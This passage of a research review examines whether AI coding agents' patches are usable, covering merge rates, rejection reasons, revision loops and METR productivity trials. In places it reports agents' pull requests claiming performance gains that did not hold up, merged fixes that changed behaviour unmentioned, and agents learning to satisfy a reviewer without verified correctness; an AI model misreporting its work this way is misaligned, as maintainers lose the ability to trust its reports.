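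| GPT-5.5 | With list | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The list brought GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 below the human average for erosion, so much of the untidiness came from what the researchers had asked for. But the code still tended to get worse from round to round, and only GPT-5.4 finished with better code than it started with. GPT-5.5 also fully passed 11 fewer rounds with the list than with basic instructions. Some of that drop may be an artefact, since the figures for basic instructions come from each model's best run.

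*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) reports a similar decline in correctness. Across 13 agents and 26 tasks, the average pass rate fell from 46.7% in the first round to 21.3% in the fifth. But later requests may be harder, and neither benchmark separates that from the effect of building on poor code.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) does separate them, by giving an agent the same later task on two versions of a project, one with the developers' earlier patches and one with the agent's own. In one case, both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks, but only the developers had defined a short name that worked throughout the file. Code that the project added later relied on that name. When the agent had to make a scheduling program accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays, it succeeded on the developers' version. On its own version,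 eight of the 10 tests failed because of the missing name, which had nothing to do with weekdays. This single case illustrates how a patch can pass every available test and still make later work fail.

### Revising after comments

The most direct experiment on whether feedback closes the gap between passing tests and being ready for use would have maintainers review a patch, let the agent revise it, and review it again. Few experiments do this. The closest ones use a model as the reviewer, or use tests to judge the revised work.

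*CodeHOI* (2026) measures how a reviewing model affects an agent's work on code that reconstructs how a hand moves an object. The agent wrote a first version, the reviewing model commented on it, and the agent could revise it up to three times. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and with GPT-6.1 Sol, revision solved 10 tasks that the first version had failed but lost five that it had solved, for a net gain of five. Losses were possible because the system chose which version to keep without access to the correct answers. Depending on the model, 80.7% to 91.3% of the results that the reviewing system accepted were correct.

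A second attempt may succeed simply because it is another attempt, so in a control experiment the agent started afresh each round, without its earlier code or the comments. When revising, the agent solved nine of the tasks in this comparison after two rounds. When starting afresh, it solved as many, but only after three rounds and at 1.7 times the cost.

In *FormaTheoria* (2026), agents translated sections of mathematical text into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A reviewing agent returned each section for revision until satisfied with it. It accepted three of the 14 sections in the first round, seven in the second, three in the third and the last in the fourth. Nobody independently checked the accepted sections, so these figures show that the agents learned to satisfy the reviewer, but not that the translations were right.

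Developers also reject many of the comments that reviewing models make. In a study cited by *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), they rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer. Some comments were wrong or redundant, and others conflicted with the project's practice. An agent that obeyed every comment would make many edits that the project's maintainers would have to remove. It is also unclear whether separate rounds of review are better than letting a model think for longer. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no study that compared the two on code quality with the same amount of computing.

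Newer benchmarks more closely resemble real review. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns 234 comments that human reviewers made on 184 pull requests into tests. An agent revises each patch using an automated reviewer's comments, and the tests check whether the revision fixed what the human had objected to. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) uses a simulated user who reveals requirements gradually through feedback. Neither benchmark has a maintainer judge whether the final patch is fit to merge. Public repositories record such decisions. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites a finding that only 15.4% of merged agent pull requests had needed human intervention, but those revisions were not randomly assigned.

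### What several attempts are worth

Suppose a maintainer accepts each attempt with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.5³, or 0.125, so the chance of at least one acceptance is 0.875. An agent that succeeds on half of its tasks with one attempt would then succeed, on average, on seven out of eight with three.

Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others and a model that misinterprets a project once is likely to do so again. Suppose the maintainer accepts 90% of attempts at half of the tasks and 10% at the other half. The first attempt still succeeds 50% of the time. After three attempts, the agent has succeeded at least once on 99.9% of the easier tasks but only 27.1% of the harder ones, for an average of 63.5%.

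Comments can instead raise the chance that later attempts are accepted, by telling the agent what to fix. In *FormaTheoria*, the reviewer accepted 21% of the 14 sections in the first round and all of them within four rounds. If each later attempt had independently had the same 21% chance, only about nine would have been accepted by then. A reviewer may also become more lenient over time, and a revision may break something that worked before, as happened in *CodeHOI*.

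Every attempt also needs a reviewer. If each attempt independently has a 0.5 chance of being accepted, 100 tasks require 100 first reviews, 50 second reviews and 25 third reviews. That makes 175 reviews for 87.5 accepted patches, or two per acceptance. With the mixture of easier and harder tasks, about 191 reviews produce 63.5 accepted patches, or three per acceptance. Most of the extra reviews go to patches that will never be accepted.

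METR's pilot provides rough figures for judging when this effort saves time. Doing the work from scratch took 78 minutes on average, and repairing an agent's patch would have taken 42. The developer therefore saves time only if instructing the agent and reading its work take less than 36 minutes. If writing the instructions takes 10 minutes and reading the patch takes 20, the developer saves six minutes. With a second 20-minute reading, the whole process takes 14 minutes longer than working from scratch, unless the agent's revision has also reduced the repair time.

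The calculation assumes that every patch is worth repairing. If the developer has to throw some away and start again, then using the agent saves time on average only if:

instructing + reading < p × (78 − 42)

Here p is the share of patches worth repairing. If p is one half, the developer has only 18 minutes for both. The four patches that passed the pilot's tests needed less repair time, averaging 26 minutes, which would leave 52 minutes. But those tests came from the finished human solution, and a developer starting new work usually has no such tests to pick out the better patches.

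The pilot used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a current agent's patches would probably need less repair. A team can put its own times into the same formula. It should count the minutes its people spend, and include the agent's working time only when someone has to wait for it.

### Comparing agents with people

People also revise their work after review, as those who wrote METR's reference patches had done. First-attempt acceptance indicates how much correction a maintainer can expect when a patch arrives, while final acceptance indicates how much usable work the project will eventually get. Final acceptance means little without the number of reviews and the time they took.

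A fair comparison would give agents and programmers the same new issues, the same written conventions and the same number of chances to revise. After each round, maintainers would decide whether to accept each change without knowing who wrote it, and record how many minutes they spent. An agent might do worse than the programmers in round one but match them by round three, and researchers could use the recorded minutes to judge whether the extra rounds were worth the maintainers' time.

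## Records of agent pull requests in public repositories

Developers use agents on real projects, and GitHub keeps a public record of the results. For each pull request, the record shows who opened it, what reviewers wrote, which edits followed and whether anyone merged it. These records cover far more work than any experiment, and they show decisions people made on actual projects. But nobody assigned the tasks at random, and people often closed a pull request without saying why.

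Most studies use AIDev, a collection of pull requests by agents such as OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers identify an agent's work by traces such as a bot account, a branch name beginning with `codex/`, or the line "Generated with Claude Code". According to *Merged, Not Measured*, one release of AIDev held 932,791 pull requests and a later one 2.7 million. Most researchers analyse only the small part from repositories with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. Nearly all the data dates from 2025, so it describes agents that newer models have since surpassed.

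### How often projects merge agents' work

Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, counted the outcomes of 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories. Projects had merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. They had merged 82.6% of the pull requests from Codex, 53.8% from Devin and 43.0% from Copilot.

Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, counted outcomes for 8,106 bug fixes, and *Merged, Not Measured* counted them for 1,262 changes meant to make software faster. The merge rates below exclude pull requests that were still open. Much of the difference between agents comes from who does the merging, so the rates are not a reliable ranking of agents.

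| Agent | Bug fixes merged | Performance fixes merged | Who usually merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 85% | 73% | The person running the agent |
| Cursor | 77% | 42% | The person running the agent |
| Claude Code | 73% | 73% | The person running the agent |
| Copilot | 54% | 50% | Someone else |
| Devin | 44% | 30% | Someone else |

Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests under the account of the person running them. That person also merged 81% to 95% of the accepted performance fixes, depending on the agent. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so someone else has to accept their work. A high merge rate for Codex therefore often means that developers approved their own agent's work.

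People merged 306 performance fixes written by their own agents, 209 of them within an hour. Of those 209 fast merges, 97% have no written comment from a person. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was meant to store frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. But the new code never sets the stored value it checks, so the library still recomputes the frequencies each time it draws decoded audio.

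Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found that the median Codex pull request took half a minute to merge. They suggest that developers may have reviewed the work in a chat window first, so a fast merge does not prove that nobody read the code. If developers did review it there, they also discarded some bad attempts, which are missing from the pull request records.

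Popescu and colleagues collected about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025 without requiring a minimum number of stars. About 75% of those from Codex were in repositories with no stars, as were 52% of those from Claude Code and 40.5% of those by people. The owner of such a repository may be the only person there to review a change. Studies of popular repositories avoid this problem, but they leave out most of the pull requests that agents make.

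### Claude Code compared with the same developers' own work

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison with human work. It matches 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025, across 157 projects, with 567 that the same developers made in the same repositories without an agent.

| Outcome | With Claude Code | Without an agent |
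|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged with no further commits, as a share of those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Merged with no further commits, as a share of all submitted | 46.0% | 53.3% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |

Chance would not explain the seven-point gap in acceptance, but it could explain the difference in the share of merged pull requests that needed no revision. Developers also used Claude Code for a different mix of tasks. Among the merged pull requests that the researchers classified, 18.8% of those made with Claude Code involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the others, and 40% had more than one purpose, compared with 12%.

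Of the 214 agent pull requests that were revised before being merged, 47.7% had a bug fixed, 29.0% had their documentation updated and 27.1% had code restructured. About one in five of all the merged agent pull requests therefore had a bug fixed after the first commit. Claude helped write some of the revisions in 41.1% of the revised pull requests, so it is unclear how much of the repair people did themselves.

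Watanabe and colleagues' count of unrevised work is approximate because they treat every commit after the first as a revision. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) point out in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* that agents often make several commits before a pull request opens. But a developer can also rewrite a branch so that several commits appear as one, which hides revisions.

The matching also excluded 176 agent pull requests for which Watanabe and colleagues could not find enough human ones by the same author. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who rely on agents for nearly everything. In the broader sample that Popescu and colleagues collected, projects merged a higher share of pull requests from Claude Code and Codex than from people. Whether agents or people have the higher merge rate depends on which projects and developers a study includes.

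### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Alam and colleagues read 326 of the 2,113 bug fixes that projects had closed without merging, and assigned each one a main reason.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Another pull request had resolved the issue | 22.1% |
| Tests failed | 18.1% |
| The fix was wrong or incomplete | 15.3% |
| Automatic closure after inactivity | 9.2% |
| The issue had become unimportant or obsolete | 8.0% |
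| Reviewers started but never finished | 5.5% |
| Maintainers declined the fix after revisions | 4.9% |
| Nobody reviewed it | 4.6% |
| No explanation | 4.0% |
| Deployment failed | 3.1% |
| Other | 3.1% |
| The software would not build | 2.1% |

Failed tests, wrong fixes, and failures to build or deploy account for about 39% of the rejections. In another 30%, the project no longer needed the change, so a fix might have been correct and still been rejected.

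Other researchers who sorted rejections by hand got very different results. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 353 rejections from repositories with at least 500 stars. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers 306 rejected bug fixes. The table groups each study's categories into three.

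| Study | Rejections | Fault in the code or design | Other reasons | No clear reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | 326 bug fixes | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 of all kinds | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes | 17% | 33% | 49% |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | 480 performance fixes | 20% | 19% | 61% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 of all kinds | 4% | 32% | 64% |

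The biggest disagreement is over pull requests closed without comment. Alam and colleagues looked for a reason in the commit history and linked issues, where they could see, for example, that another change had already solved the problem. Abujadallah and colleagues classified 151 of their 306 cases as rejections with no clear reason.

The mix of agents in a study also affects the reasons it finds for rejection. Peralta and colleagues blamed the agent's work for 48% of Codex's rejections but 24% of Devin's. Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity, which adds many rejections that no person decided on. Abujadallah and colleagues left out Codex because they could not reliably identify its contribution to a fix. The most common reason they found for rejection was inactivity, at 17.3%.

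The categories also overlap. If a team fixed a bug another way, Abujadallah and colleagues could record that the agent had taken the wrong approach, while Alam and colleagues could record that another pull request had resolved the issue. Even within Abujadallah's study, the two coders disagreed on 93 of the 306 cases. Each study found many rejections with no documented fault, but the studies don't support any single figure for how many rejections were the agent's fault.

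A pull request rejected without explanation can be a bad patch as well as a good one. *Merged, Not Measured* reran 23 rejected performance fixes whose descriptions had reported a measured improvement. The claimed gain held up in six cases, partly in four and not at all in 13. This is only weak evidence about other unexplained rejections, since the sample was small and an AI agent had to invent the workload for 16 of the 23.

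### The effect of who submits the change

Whether a change gets merged can depend on who proposes it. In crewAI, a framework for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text sent to a language model. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request eight days later for inactivity. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

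*Merged, Not Measured* compares pull requests by agents and people in five repositories, including this one, over the first half of 2025. Devin opened nearly all the agent pull requests. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the humans', but human authors could often merge their own work without approval, while bots could not. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people. Among pull requests that another person had approved, the projects merged 95% of the agents' and 96% of the humans'.

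A project's record of merging agent pull requests also predicts whether it will accept new ones. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of new performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Some projects may refuse agents' work, and others may attract people who use agents well.

Within a project, the code still affects whether a fix is merged. The researchers formed 40 pairs, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository, and asked a language model which it would merge, without telling it the outcomes. It picked the merged fix in 33 of them, often because the rejected one added caches, options or helper code that the problem did not seem to need. The comparison somewhat favours the merged fixes, because some may have improved during review before the model saw them. The model may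 also have seen the outcomes in its training data.

### What happens during review

Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one review was the feature most strongly associated with a pull request being merged. Large changes were less likely to be merged, as were branches whose history someone had overwritten during the review, which makes it hard for reviewers to see what is new. Neither the number of commits nor the presence of tests made a clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other features.

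To find out why, they read 60 pull requests, half of them merged. In 32 of the 60, the reviewer made specific requests and the agent's revisions moved towards what the reviewer wanted. Projects merged 30 of those 32 and none of the other 28. The most common problems among the rest were disagreement over design (10 cases) and incomplete solutions (seven).

Revising a pull request further does not help if the changes leave the objection unresolved. Alam and colleagues describe an agent that tried to fix a version conflict in Azure Cloud Shell, Microsoft's browser-based command line. The agent made several commits in response to reviewers' comments, but the automated checks kept failing, and a maintainer closed the pull request.

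Nachuma and Zibran's result doesn't prove that good review exchanges cause merges. Reviewers may comment mainly on changes that already look promising. The label is also partly circular, because an exchange that moves towards what the reviewer wants is likely to end in acceptance. The controlled revision experiments described earlier avoid these problems, but few of them had maintainers judge the revisions.

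Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged agent pull requests and found no visible round of feedback in 79.1% of them. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after comments, and in another 7.7% a reviewer edited the code directly. Nachuma and Zibran, by contrast, found a productive exchange in every merged case they read. The difference probably comes from sampling. Nachuma and Zibran chose some of their 60 cases deliberately, and nearly half of Peralta's sample came from Codex. Reviewers had taken part in only one of Codex's 167 merged pull requests, compared with 29 of Copilot's 49.

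Even a visible review may not involve a person. In crewAI, 220 of 283 agent pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account saying that a crew of AI agents had written the review. On 162 of those 220, it was the only comment from anyone other than the pull request's author.

When people do comment, they sometimes draw on knowledge that a test of the changed code would not capture. In Phoenix, a tool for evaluating AI systems, an agent documented one way of evaluating data, and a reviewer pointed out that developers more commonly used another function, defined in a file the agent had not touched. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) searched 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests for similar references to existing code outside the change and found them in 6.5%. This is probably an underestimate because the search method misses many. The references were more common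 in larger repositories, but human pull requests showed a similar pattern, so this is not clearly a weakness of agents.

Adding tests does not reliably help a pull request get merged. Haque and colleagues found that the share of agent pull requests that added or changed tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Yet projects merged 85.2% of Codex's pull requests with tests and 86.2% of those without. For Devin, the figures were 44.1% and 60.6%. Pull requests with tests were also larger, which may have hidden some of the benefit of adding them.

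### Whether merged changes deliver what they promise

A merge records that someone accepted a change. *Merged, Not Measured* tested whether 30 merged performance fixes worked by building each project with and without the fix and running the same operation 12 times per version at three workload sizes. It counted a fix as working if, at the largest size, the fix cut the operation's median resource use by at least 5%, the gain was too large to be chance, and it reached any figure promised in the pull request.

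Eighteen of the fixes met this standard. Of the other 12, three made the software faster but by less than promised, six produced no significant gain and three made it slower.

A merged pull request can still contain bugs or make code slower in some cases. In java-util, a library of Java tools, an agent replaced a simple scan through a list of keys with a binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving a sorted list. The new version was 4.8 times faster with 600 keys, but 9% slower with the four keys in the pull request's own test. It also failed to find a key if the user had added the keys in descending order, a bug that the project fixed later.

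The researchers generated extra tests for the changed lines and found that 14 of the 30 fixes altered the software's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. In 10 of those, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs the function should handle. For example, after one fix, a program that limits how often each client can send requests began letting blocked clients through once more than 1,024 were active.

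In 17 of the 28 cases where the researchers could run a fix's tests on the old code, the tests passed there too, so they could not show that the fix had improved anything. This is partly because a speed-up should not change a program's results, so an ordinary test should pass both before and after. But even tests meant to check speed can be too loose. One, from another pull request in the study, required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds when the old code already took about 0.04 milliseconds. SWE-bench avoids this problem because every task has a test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

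The failure rate of nine in 30 may be higher than the rate for performance fixes in general, because the researchers chose fixes that they could build and run without a network, database or user interface. This favoured small changes, whose gains are easily lost. The result also can't be compared with the six in 23 rejected fixes whose claims held up, because the researchers chose and measured those differently. The two figures therefore don't show whether maintainers tend to pick the fixes that work.

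A merge is therefore a proxy too. It is closer to real use than a test result, because someone chose to put the change into a project, but a merged change may still not work. The paper also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that merging was a poor guide to the quality of the code afterwards.

### How much merged code people rewrite or remove

Developers might replace agents' code sooner if it were harder to work with. Popescu and colleagues sampled 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each of five agents and for people, taking the first commit with real content from each pull request. They checked what had happened to each commit after three days, one week and three weeks.

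Nearly half of the human commits still had every added line intact after three days. The share was lower for every agent at all three points in time. Agents' files were also rewritten more, and slightly more of their lines were gone. Most of the extra rewriting happened in the first few days.

The differences, measured with Cliff's delta, are statistically significant but small. Cliff's delta compares every agent commit with every human commit. It is the share of pairs in which one side scores higher minus the share in which the other does, so 0 means no difference and 1 means that one side always scores higher. The human advantage in survival was between 0.05 and 0.14, and the gap in rewriting and deletion was between about 0.04 and 0.29.

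Rewriting is also an ambiguous sign of quality. A line may change because it was wrong, because the project is growing quickly, or because a formatting tool moved a bracket. The study counts changes from the moment the agent makes the commit, so some of the rewriting may have happened during review, before the merge. Three weeks is also too short to show whether code becomes hard to maintain. The study is therefore weak evidence that agents' code is less stable, and it does not show that the code is worse.

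Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome because projects may revert changes for routine reasons, such as a redesign. A stronger study would follow agent and human changes of the same kind for months and record why people altered them.

### Why acceptance rates cannot be subtracted from benchmark scores

Subtracting an agent's merge rate from its benchmark score doesn't measure the gap between passing tests and being ready for use, because the two rates come from different tasks, often different models, and different stages of the work. Datasets usually list only the product, such as Codex, and the company may have changed the model behind it several times.

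Tasks in SWE-bench and in public repositories differ in difficulty and in whether the project needs the change. Every SWE-bench task comes from a human change that a project wanted enough to merge, while agents in public repositories also work on issues that someone else is already fixing or that nobody considers important.

Even a single set of records gives several acceptance rates. Of the 8,106 bug fixes that Alam and colleagues counted, projects had merged 65%. Leaving out those still open raises the rate to 71%. If the 326 rejections they read are typical, the rate rises to about 78% when changes the project no longer needed are also left out, and to about 87% when only technical failures count as rejections. These rates measure different things, and a benchmark score of 80% would be above the first three and below the last.

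The merge rate can depend even more on what people do before submitting the work. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 pass a benchmark's tests and 50 of those are usable. In one company, a developer reads all 100 and discards 30 of the unusable ones. Colleagues then merge the 50 usable patches and, by mistake, five of the 20 remaining unusable ones. The merge rate is 55 out of 70, or 79%. In a public project, a bot submits all 100 patches. Maintainers reject the 50 unusable ones, along with 20 usable ones for bugs that someone else has already fixed, so the merge rate is 30%.

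Subtracting these merge rates from the benchmark score of 60% gives a gap of −19 points in the company and 30 points in the public project, even though the agent and its patches are the same in both and the true gap between passing tests and being usable is 10 points. METR could subtract one rate from the other because the maintainers in its blinded review judged the same patches that the tests had scored.

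## Randomised trials and company records of productivity

To find out whether agents save people time, researchers have to compare work done with and without them. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which tasks or people get an agent, so on average the two groups differ only in its use.

### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a METR trial of the AI tools available from February to June 2025. They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects that the developers had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects had strict review standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

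Each developer listed real issues they wanted to resolve and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They sent their work through the project's normal review and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes the reviewer asked for. They completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each.

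The developers defined the issues before the coin flip, so AI could not improve the result by producing more code or splitting the work into more pull requests. Earlier field studies counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, all of which can rise without anyone getting more done.

Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, although almost everyone had expected AI to save time. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the issues assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for that.

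| | Change in time with AI | An issue that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers predicted reasonably well how long an issue would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times in both conditions. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and weeks of using it barely changed their minds. So a developer's impression that a tool saves time is weak evidence that it does.

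Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five: the developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation, because developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much. The trial was too small to test any of these explanations properly.

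The slowdown applies to experts working on mature code with early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues note that it does not rule out large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also expected that better models might soon speed up even these developers.

### What a benchmark would have predicted

The trial's issues allow a rough comparison with a test score. In METR's pilot, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human author's tests in 38% of its runs on 18 of these issues. If each pass had saved the developer all the work and each failure had wasted no time, a two-hour issue would have taken 74 minutes on average. That is a saving of 38%, which happens to match the experts' forecasts. The measured slowdown implies 143 minutes for the same issue.

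To explain the whole difference, handling the AI would have had to take about 68 minutes per issue. Screen recordings show that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, or 19 minutes out of 143. Prompting took time too, but probably not another 50 minutes, so most of the predicted saving must never have existed. The calculation is crude because the developers worked alongside the AI and did not hand it whole issues, but the discrepancy is large.

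The score was misleading partly because work that passed the tests still needed repair, and because the developers had no such tests to identify the good attempts. These developers were also fast when working alone, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

A forecast based on task length would have been no better. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, only slightly shorter than the average issue in the trial. The model may well have been able to do self-contained tasks of that length alone, but it would have been a mistake to treat that length as the time saved for an expert working with it.

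### Why the follow-up could not measure the effect

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and younger projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories and were paid $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the trial's estimates in February, along with its reasons for distrusting them.

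| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so chance alone could account for either saving. The selection of developers and tasks was a bigger problem. More developers now refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected most from AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

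An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten issues. Six take an hour each with or without AI, and four take two hours each by hand but one hour with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 14 hours to 10, a saving of 29%. If the developer withholds from the trial two of the four issues that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 20%. If they withhold all four, it falls to zero.

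METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved. It is harder to tell in which direction other problems biased the results. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. Some finished fewer of the tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, so work done faster may also have been worse. The cut in pay probably also made people more selective.

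METR judged that developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says more firmly that the new data suggest "material acceleration". The estimates alone would not support that judgement, which depends heavily on interviews and on the direction of the bias. The refusals show that developers strongly preferred to work with AI, but the first trial had shown that developers can prefer AI even when it slows them down. Some participants in that trial said AI made the work less tiring, which is a good reason to want it even if it saves no time.

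METR has considered several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. If METR set the tasks, developers couldn't withhold any, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them would also stop them from choosing tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

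### Other trials and newer tools

Trials outside METR have mostly found gains, which vary with the work and the people. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a basic JavaScript web server as quickly as possible. According to Becker and colleagues, those with GitHub Copilot, then a tool for suggesting code, were 56% faster. The task required no knowledge of an existing project, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs. A later trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found an average gain of 26%. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that most of this gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. The trial therefore fits METR's first result better than its average suggests.

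For the agents of 2026, much of the evidence comes from studies without random assignment. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January. They projected how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without the tools, based on the output of engineers who never adopted either one. The adopters merged 24% more than projected, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain lasted through April. As a check, the researchers tested for an effect as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, and found none.

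The check makes it less likely that the method itself produced the gain, but engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, and something else may have changed for the adopters in January. A second analysis compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks without them, and 50% more when they used them on five or more days. A week full of easy coding tasks could raise both tool use and merged pull requests, so the researchers do not treat this as cause and effect. They also acknowledge that the number of merged pull requests doesn't measure the value they deliver, and that Microsoft sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

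People's own estimates are higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a day works much faster, but adds little value if the project hardly needed it. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

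Studies also measure different things under the same name. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 indicators of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, but a single study typically uses five. They conclude that the tools can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer that holds in every setting.

### What Anthropic's records show

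Companies that use agents every day have more recent data. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By September the share was over 90%, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). Code contributed per engineer was eight times its 2024 level in the second quarter and about 45 times that level in the third.

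These figures show that a large software company runs on code that an agent wrote. Nobody could have said that in early 2025, and it means that agents' work is not generally unusable. The exact share depends on what is counted, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that this choice can change the result a great deal. In January, an Anthropic engineer told Fortune (2026) that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, a higher figure than the one Anthropic published for May.

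The share of merged code that an agent wrote does not measure how often its work was ready without help. If an engineer rejects three drafts and merges the fourth, Claude has still written 100% of the merged code. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing the work, and an automated reviewer checks each change before it is merged. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Even at Anthropic, Claude took part in over 90% of research and development but led only 26% of the tasks, according to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026).

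Another Anthropic figure comes closer to measuring unaided readiness. In May 2026, Claude needed no correction to complete 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and staff may have changed the kinds of task they gave it.

Lines of code do not measure value either, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A more informative example is from April, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut a class of errors by a factor of one thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes did not save four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them, but the drop in errors is a real outcome that the company could measure.

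### From lines of code to useful output

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for a researcher's total output. He assumed that output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The estimate falls if code written with AI takes more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, Kwa's rough middle value, gives 4.4 times the code and about 2.1 times the output. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree with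 his assumptions.

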